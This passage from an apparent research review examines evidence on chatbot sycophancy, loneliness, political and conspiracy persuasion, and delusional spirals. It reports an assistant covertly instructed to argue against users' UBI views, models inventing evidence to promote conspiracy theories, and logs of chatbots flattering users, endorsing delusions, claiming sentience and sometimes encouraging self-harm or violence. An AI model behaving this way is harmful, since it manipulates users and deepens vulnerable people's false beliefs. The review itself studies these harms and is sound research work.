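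The study does not show that people want more flattery than they already get, because participants could not choose an ordinary chatbot. In earlier experiments, people rated extra-sycophantic chatbots no higher than ordinary ones, and sometimes lower. Each conversation lasted only three turns, and a preference formed that quickly may fade, as much of the warm chatbots' early appeal did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

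### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers varied how people talked to the chatbot, rather than how much it agreed with them. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

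The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes. But in all conditions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including greater loneliness and dependence.

This link is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control how much time people spent with the chatbot beyond the daily task. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would help, but it would not account for events during the trial. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier at the end, even if the chatbot had no effect. Since every group used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

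Observing people for longer does not solve this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. People withdrawing from their friends for other reasons might show the same pattern.

### Trials that compared chatbots with something else

Several trials have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or do something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. However, with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would detect a small effect (d = 0.2) only about a quarter of the time.

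People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so this finding is not evidence of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

Chatbots can briefly make people feel less lonely. In a week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to about 29 straight after it. But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring.

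A two-week trial found that texting another student eased loneliness more than talking to a chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) asked 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot running on GPT-4o mini, or write one sentence in a journal each day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, though 404 Media puts the drop in loneliness at about 2% with both the chatbot and the journal.

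The clearest benefits over several weeks came from an app designed to encourage users to connect with other people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave about 243 of 486 American students access to Flourish for six weeks, while the others waited. Its chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them and recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment or expressing gratitude. A weekly report summarises their moods. The researchers call this a personalised feedback loop, and in this case the loop includes what users do in the real world.

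Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app, whose sense of belonging also rose. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The waiting group had no alternative activity, so some of the benefit may have come from attention or from expecting to feel better. Cachia and colleagues also did not test the chatbot separately from the activities, so the activities may have caused much of the effect. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

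### Taking the chatbot away

Most of the trials above gave people a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

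During the two weeks without AI, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than in the control group, and people saw others in person more often than the control group did. Their satisfaction with social contact rose by 0.14 standard deviations relative to the control group, but this just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). General well-being and mood did not change significantly. Among those who answered a survey two weeks after the study, the group that had given up AI for longer was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

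The chatbot's agreeableness is unlikely to be the main explanation, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from it. Using a chatbot might therefore lead Maya to see less of her friends, even if she never talks to it about them.

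The trial could have exaggerated the effect. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and may have tried harder to be sociable or reported what they thought the researchers expected. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the control group, so the people who remained in each group may not have been fully comparable. The statistical method allows for missing answers only if the information collected explains why they are missing.

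How much giving up AI reduced people's loneliness did not depend on how much time they had spent with it each day. If heavy use were the main cause of loneliness, as the correlation in Fang and colleagues' trial might suggest, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The reduction was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer overall, perhaps because it had become a more established part of their routines.

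What people expect of each other may also take more than a few weeks to change. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial that follows people for several months to test whether different kinds of chatbot use change how they see, judge and treat others. The trial is due to finish in December 2026.

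## A field experiment on beliefs in everyday use

In the trials that lasted weeks, researchers either chose the topics of conversation or measured people's social lives rather than changes in a particular belief. In everyday use, people decide what to ask, and a chatbot can influence a belief only in conversations where the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tracked one political opinion through three months of everyday use.

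### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked people who already used another chatbot to bring over a document describing their preferences, which the new assistant read before answering. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it.

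The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group of 1,422, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it followed naturally from a topic such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups had the same assistant without the instruction. During the final survey, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their opinion of UBI.

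Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point (not significant) and the open conversation by 21 points. The covert arguments had no significant effect in any of the seven weekly surveys, and there was no sign that their effect built up over time.

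The tenfold difference partly reflects timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last read about UBI days or weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, the effect of the open conversation would fall to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

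### How seldom the subject came up

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI to 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

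The table shows approximate averages for each person in the covert group, calculated in part from the paper's totals.

| Conversations over the eight weeks | Average per person |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 65 |
| With a message that might lead the assistant to raise UBI | 18 |
| In which the assistant mentioned UBI | 2.2 |
| In which it clearly argued the assigned side | 1.2 |

The subject therefore rarely came up, partly because users seldom said anything that gave the assistant a chance to raise it, and partly because the assistant usually didn't raise it when it had the chance. Making the assistant more insistent would have increased users' exposure to the subject, but also the risk that they noticed.

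Most other political subjects would have come up even less. The researchers chose UBI because it relates to everyday questions about work and money. Only 0.3% of conversations on their platform concerned immigration, and 0.04% abortion. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. That share rose by about 20% in states holding primary elections. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

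The assistant argued its side for only roughly half of the group, but that doesn't fully explain the small effect. If the whole effect came from those people, it would be 0.068 standard deviations for them, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also much shorter in covert conversations. The sentences naming UBI totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

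Velez and colleagues also report that people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded, although they received more than twice as many covert arguments (1.87 on average, compared with 0.78). This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter, because even if the effect had been proportional to the number of arguments, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, far too little for the trial to detect.

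### How quickly opinions drift back

The covert effect was larger among people who had recently given the assistant a chance to comment on the economy. It was 0.10 standard deviations for those who had done so within a day of the final survey and 0.06 for those within a week. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and people who often discuss the economy may differ from others. Still, the pattern suggests that the effect of brief mentions soon fades.

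An earlier pilot on the same platform measured more directly how the effect fades. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had told either to emphasise the benefits of social media for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer significant. Between the first two surveys, it shrank by about a sixth per week.

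A rough calculation shows how often a subject would have to come up for shifts in opinion to build up. Suppose each argument moves opinion by one unit and a sixth of the accumulated shift disappears each week. With 1.2 arguments spread over eight weeks, as in the covert group, about 0.7 units would remain on average at the end. With one argument a week, 4.6 units would remain, and with three a week, almost 14. Real people would probably respond less to the tenth argument than to the first, so the larger figures are upper limits. Even so, the same small effect per argument could produce no visible change on a subject that rarely comes up and a considerable one on a subject the user raises every few days.

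If Maya's irritation with Dana faded at the same rate, a weekly conversation would have to add about 20% to it just to keep it level. A grudge against a friend may well fade more slowly than an opinion about social media.

### Arguing against users is not the same as agreeing with them

The experiment tested whether a chatbot can quietly change people's minds, not whether it reinforces what they already think. The researchers fixed the assistant's side at the start, and it kept arguing that side even if a user changed their mind about UBI. The experiment therefore repeated the second link of the loop, in which answers affect the user, but left out the third, in which the user's new view shapes the next answer.

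Users also have more reason to resist a chatbot that contradicts them. The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. In the short experiments described earlier, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased, even though these chatbots made their opinions more extreme. An assistant that sided with its users might therefore have had a larger effect without arousing suspicion.

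The subject also matters. Few people have a reason to keep returning to UBI, whereas Maya brings up Dana unprompted because the friendship is bothering her. Personal relationships were also an uncommon topic in the trial that paid people to give up ChatGPT. But the topic's overall share could be the same whether many people occasionally mentioned a friend or a few discussed the same friend every night, and a loop is much more likely to develop in the second case.

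### Conversations that correct a false belief

Chatbots can shift even a firm belief when the whole conversation is about it. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The trials that established the method were reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

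According to figures Costello and colleagues corrected in September 2026, the two experiments included 2,044 believers, and the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. The effect was still present after two months. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell.

To find out why this works, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed or changed one part of the conversation at a time in *Just the Facts*. The table shows the average fall in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the main versions in their first experiment.

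| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI informed people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the full conversation. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so the other features may still matter somewhat. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People who trusted AI less still changed their beliefs, as did people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues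 (2026) similarly attribute AI's advantage over champion debaters and professional canvassers to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information.

These conversations contain the first two steps of a feedback loop that leads towards correction. The user's reasons shape the answer, and the answer weakens the belief. Since one message produces most of the effect, it seems to come mainly from the evidence and much less from any build-up over the conversation.

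This makes correction harder in a case like Maya's, where the chatbot has only her account to go on. It could still encourage her to consider Dana's side, but that may be closest to the experiment's version without evidence, which relied more on stories and appeals to empathy and had about a third of the usual effect.

Correcting information may also do little when people's reasons are not false beliefs. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), people spent an average of six and a half minutes discussing bowel cancer screening with a chatbot. The conversation did not change how important they considered any of 13 possible reasons for hesitating.

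### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can use the same kind of conversation to strengthen a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards produced similar changes in belief.

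When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote a theory, it still raised belief by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as Chandra and colleagues' factual chatbot did in simulation.

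The last experiment explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14 points. Whether a model raises or lowers belief therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

The induced beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. But this correction came immediately and began with an admission. Maya could expect neither from a chatbot that had been agreeing with her for weeks.

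People were also reluctant to share their new beliefs. In the last experiment, no model that argued for a theory significantly increased the share of people willing to post in its favour on social media. This reluctance might weaken a feedback loop that runs through other people, but someone can repeat a suspicion to a chatbot in private without the same risk to their reputation.

### Correction over a month

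The conspiracy trials measured the lasting effects of a single conversation. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested repeated correction. Their 67 participants judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with a chatbot made their judgements about 21 percentage points more accurate. But their unaided accuracy on new items, tested straight after these discussions, fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of the decline came from failing to recognise fake items.

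Rani and colleagues suggest that people were becoming dependent on the chatbot. Tiredness is another possible explanation, because accuracy at the start of each session, before any discussion, did not fall significantly. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, and each person judged only four new items per session, so the later items may also have been harder. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that repeated correction teaches people to spot falsehoods themselves. If correction doesn't teach this, a user whose chatbot has been correcting them would have little protection once it started agreeing with them.

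## Records of real conversations and reports of severe cases

It would be unethical to give people a delusion to see how it grows, as Mehta and colleagues point out, so trials cannot test the outcome that critics of chatbots fear most. The evidence on delusions comes from chat logs that users have handed over, companies' statistics and doctors' notes. These records cover real use, in some cases over years, but people were not randomly assigned to heavy use.

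### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, some came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and journalists referred others. All 19 people's logs showed signs of delusion because the researchers left out logs that did not, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common delusions are.

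About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient. In one log, a chatbot's mistaken explanation led a user discussing physics to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. Another user began with screenplay writing and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

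The research team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. For most codes, a score of 7 or higher counted as a match.

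By this count, chatbots showed at least one marker of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. (A chart in the same paper puts sycophancy at more than 70%, probably because it gives every participant equal weight. One person's log contains 31% of all the messages.)

The 80% includes more than flattery. One of the most common markers, found in 36% of chatbot messages, was a summary of what the user had just said, which is often just good listening. A more informative figure is the 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. But the researchers did not code ordinary users' logs for comparison, so nobody knows how far even this figure is above normal.

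The counts are also probably too high. Moore and colleagues compared the model's labels with the majority view of three human readers on 560 messages, and the two agreed 78% of the time. But half of those messages were drawn from ones the model had already flagged. The other 280 were chosen at random, and of these the model flagged 49 and the human readers only 25. If that ratio held for every code, the true frequencies would be about half of those reported, though agreement varied a good deal from code to code.

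For the two most serious codes, the researchers read every flagged message themselves. They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of the suicide and self-harm cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. They encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 17%.

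### Affection and long conversations

Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot declared romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues suggest that such behaviour may keep people talking, but note that the causation could run the other way.

Their method makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The analysis adjusts for each message's position as a fraction of the conversation's length. But a message at the halfway point has 500 messages after it in a conversation of 1,000, and only ten in a conversation of 20. The result therefore largely reflects the fact that declarations of love occur in long conversations. If people usually need a few hundred messages before they declare affection, the figures would look much the same even if the declarations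 did not prolong the conversations.

There is better evidence that the chatbots returned users' affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Warm messages also drew warm replies in the 2023 experiment with a supposedly caring chatbot, but that loop lasted half an hour, whereas some of the 19 people exchanged tens of thousands of messages over many months.

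### Who keeps a delusion going

Mehta and colleagues used the same group's logs to estimate how strongly each side influenced the other, and for how long. In their model, every message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so too, and this push fades with each turn. For the chatbot's next message, the equation is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

α is the baseline, z₁ and z₂ are the fading totals of the chatbot's and the user's earlier endorsements, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights on these totals. A matching equation covers the user's next message. The last column of the table gives the average influence over all messages as a multiple of the baseline odds.

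| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message makes the chatbot much more likely to respond in kind, but only briefly. The chatbot's influence on the user starts out weaker and becomes the larger of the two after about two turns, when either would raise the odds of a delusional message by less than a fifth. The chatbot's influence accumulates because the chatbot endorsed delusions so often, in 28.6% of its messages compared with 15.3% of the users'.

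The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A model processes its earlier answers again each time it replies, so once it has told someone that they have discovered a new branch of mathematics, it tends to keep making similar claims. These figures suggest that a chatbot's consistency with its own mistakes may matter at least as much as sycophancy, the usual explanation for delusional spirals, and that an agreeable chatbot that could drop a bad idea might do less damage than one that kept repeating it.

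However, much of the same pattern could arise simply because a conversation stays on one topic. If it stays on faster-than-light travel for fifty messages, many of them will be labelled delusional, and in the model this will look like messages influencing one another. The labels are not fully independent either, because the language model that judged each message was also given the three before it. Mehta and colleagues also modelled only the chatbots' endorsements, not their corrections, so the analysis can't show whether disagreement would have helped.

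### A million and a half conversations with Claude

The 19 logs show severe cases in detail but not how rare they are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and two academic groups, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

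- **Distorted beliefs:** the chatbot confirms false beliefs or makes things up.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot.
- **Distorted actions:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages.

The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For value judgements and actions, the severe rate was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. These figures cover conversations that could mislead someone, whether or not they did. The severe category for beliefs includes cases where the chatbot invented facts as well as cases where it confirmed delusions. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and most of those users still held it when the conversation ended.

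The study found no sign in this sample that users' value judgements had changed in ways that conflicted with their own values, but it could have detected such a change only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Someone whose chatbot had persuaded them to think badly of a friend would be unlikely to express regret that soon.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, like Maya's, carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those on software development. When chatbots distorted beliefs, they most often did so by agreeing with the user, and the beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users repeatedly asked for such verdicts and rarely questioned them.

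Most conversations with distorted beliefs escalated, with users building on each confirmation, while most of those with moral verdicts stayed at the same level. On this evidence, Maya's chatbot might keep telling her that Dana is selfish without the accusation escalating. But the finding is rough, because it comes from a model's reading of summaries of groups of conversations, 132 of them in the case of beliefs.

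Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately, so they could not track users across conversations or say how many were affected. People in the eight-week experiment on basic income averaged 65 conversations. If severe distortion of beliefs were spread evenly across conversations, nearly 5% of people with that many would encounter it at least once. It seems more likely to be concentrated in a few people, in which case far fewer would encounter it, but they would do so repeatedly.

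### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The ratings reflected harm mainly when users had noticed it. They were lower than average only where users had acted, or judged, against their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then felt that it wasn't really theirs.

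The share of risky conversations in this sample also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The new models Anthropic had released shortly before may have contributed, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The study's data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The slow loop depends on whether training passes this preference on to the next model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed how likely the selected ones were to take over the user's judgement. The reward model therefore neither strongly reflected the users' apparent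 preference nor corrected for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest documented case of the slow loop arose when OpenAI gave users' ratings a more direct role in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the last stage of training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights of these signals determine what the model becomes. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

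A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.63, but if they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, at 0.72 to 0.64. Above about 29%, training pushes the model towards flattery in cases like this.

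Besides the ratings, the update included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that it took all of them together to weaken the main reward signal. The company also reported that remembered information made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased them generally. OpenAI has the best data on the question, but it published no figures to support either claim.

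Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Users' approval therefore helped both to shape the model and to clear it for release. A trial that measures whether people like a model is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people may like a sycophantic model.

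The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, partly in response to users' feedback, the company changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' clicks on single answers had contributed to the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes the mistake to relying on short-term feedback without considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

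User ratings changed a model that 500 million people were using each week, including how it responded to their anger and doubts. But OpenAI withdrew the model within days, so the episode covers only one turn of the loop. The loop would have amplified the flattery only if the flattered users had rated the next model's answers in a way that made it even more flattering.

The episode also can't explain the 19 logs of delusional conversations, even though GPT-4o produced 81% of the messages whose model Moore and colleagues could identify. The eleven logs with usable dates each span almost a year or more, while the withdrawn version was available for less than a week. GPT-5 was also sycophantic and endorsed delusions in these logs, but there was too little data to compare the two models.

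### How many users show signs of psychosis

The most recent company figures on psychosis among users are from October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users would be 560,000 people. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rate. At the earlier rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

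OpenAI warns that such estimates are very sensitive to detection errors. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 (0.05%), those errors would account for most of the reported figure. The system also misses some real cases, and the company has not said how many.

OpenAI's figure does not measure whether ChatGPT played any part in users' illness. Even an exact count would include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and people whose illness had nothing to do with it. Futurism nevertheless reported the 560,000 as people who may be experiencing "AI psychosis", a popular term for psychosis linked to chatbot use. OpenAI's percentage is close to the 0.076% in the Claude study only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly.

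Some overlap between psychosis and chatbot use is bound to occur by chance. Suppose one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. Among 900 million users, that would be 180,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would probably have discussed their delusions with ChatGPT. To show that chatbots add to this number, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use them.

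### What doctors have recorded

Hospital records cover patients whom doctors have already examined. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the electronic records of a large academic medical centre for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that the search found such a link in only a small fraction of mental health patients. It could find only patients whose clinicians had learned about their chatbot use and recorded it, so the true number may well be higher.

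According to Dolan, 61% of the patients with such a link were in their first episode of psychosis. People who are just becoming ill may be easier to influence because their beliefs are still forming. But first episodes often occur in young people, who may use chatbots more.

In an earlier search for harm of any kind, Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' case notes from a large psychiatric service. According to a summary by Moore and colleagues, the search found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. As in the study by Bergson and colleagues, the notes record what someone suspected at the time and don't show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

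Individual case reports at least show the order of events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, starting three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later had a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. By the time doctors saw her, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians.

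The chatbot's answers came first, and the ancestors she hallucinated match what she had asked it about. But she also had a fever and a racing heart, and doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness. Going a week without sleep can itself contribute to psychosis. The chatbot may have influenced what her delusions were about without causing them.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case, in which the delusions came before the heavy chatbot use. A 19-year-old man believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic drug. Six weeks later he had improved only slightly and had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. A record that started at this point would show heavy chatbot use alongside persistent delusions, but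 would not show which began first.

A chatbot can also do harm by interfering with treatment, whatever caused the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania was brought on by drugs. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

Pierre and colleagues (2025) report the case of a woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Such cases may not be unusual among people who seek help, as the Human Line Project reports that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. But nobody has checked those histories against medical records, and anyone who develops a mental illness has no history of it before the first episode.

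*The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how patients use language models, concludes that reports like these can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. Doctors are also more likely to write up striking cases, and a patient whose chatbot talked him out of a delusion might never come to a doctor's attention.

### Allegations in court

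Some of the most serious claims come from lawsuits and news reports. In *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, Augustin (2025) summarises a case, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, of a 56-year-old man in Connecticut with a history of alcohol misuse and a suicide attempt. His use of ChatGPT was unremarkable at first but became delusional within a few months. When he wrote that he felt watched, the chatbot told him he was right to feel that way. He allegedly went on to kill his mother. According to Futurism, ChatGPT had helped persuade him that she was involved in a plot to watch him.

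The family of a teenage boy who died by suicide has also sued OpenAI, and Futurism reports that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 alleged dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, according to Moore and colleagues. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that a court had combined several mental health cases into a single proceeding in California and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. It asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant facts.

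Families and companies both have reasons to publish selectively. Families naturally quote the most disturbing messages, and a company can point to the many times its chatbot recommended a crisis line. A court could require them to produce the complete conversations and whatever the chatbot had stored about the user, a combination researchers have rarely had.

### Memory or length?

Many of the severe cases combine long conversations with months of use, so either the length of a conversation or memory between conversations could have sustained the delusion. Five of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study submitted only one conversation, of between 125 and 1,302 messages, and each conversation showed signs of delusion. That fits the idea that one long conversation can be enough to sustain a delusion, as does the strong influence of chatbots' earlier answers on their later ones. But those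 five may have had other conversations that they did not submit, and notes from those could have influenced the ones they did.

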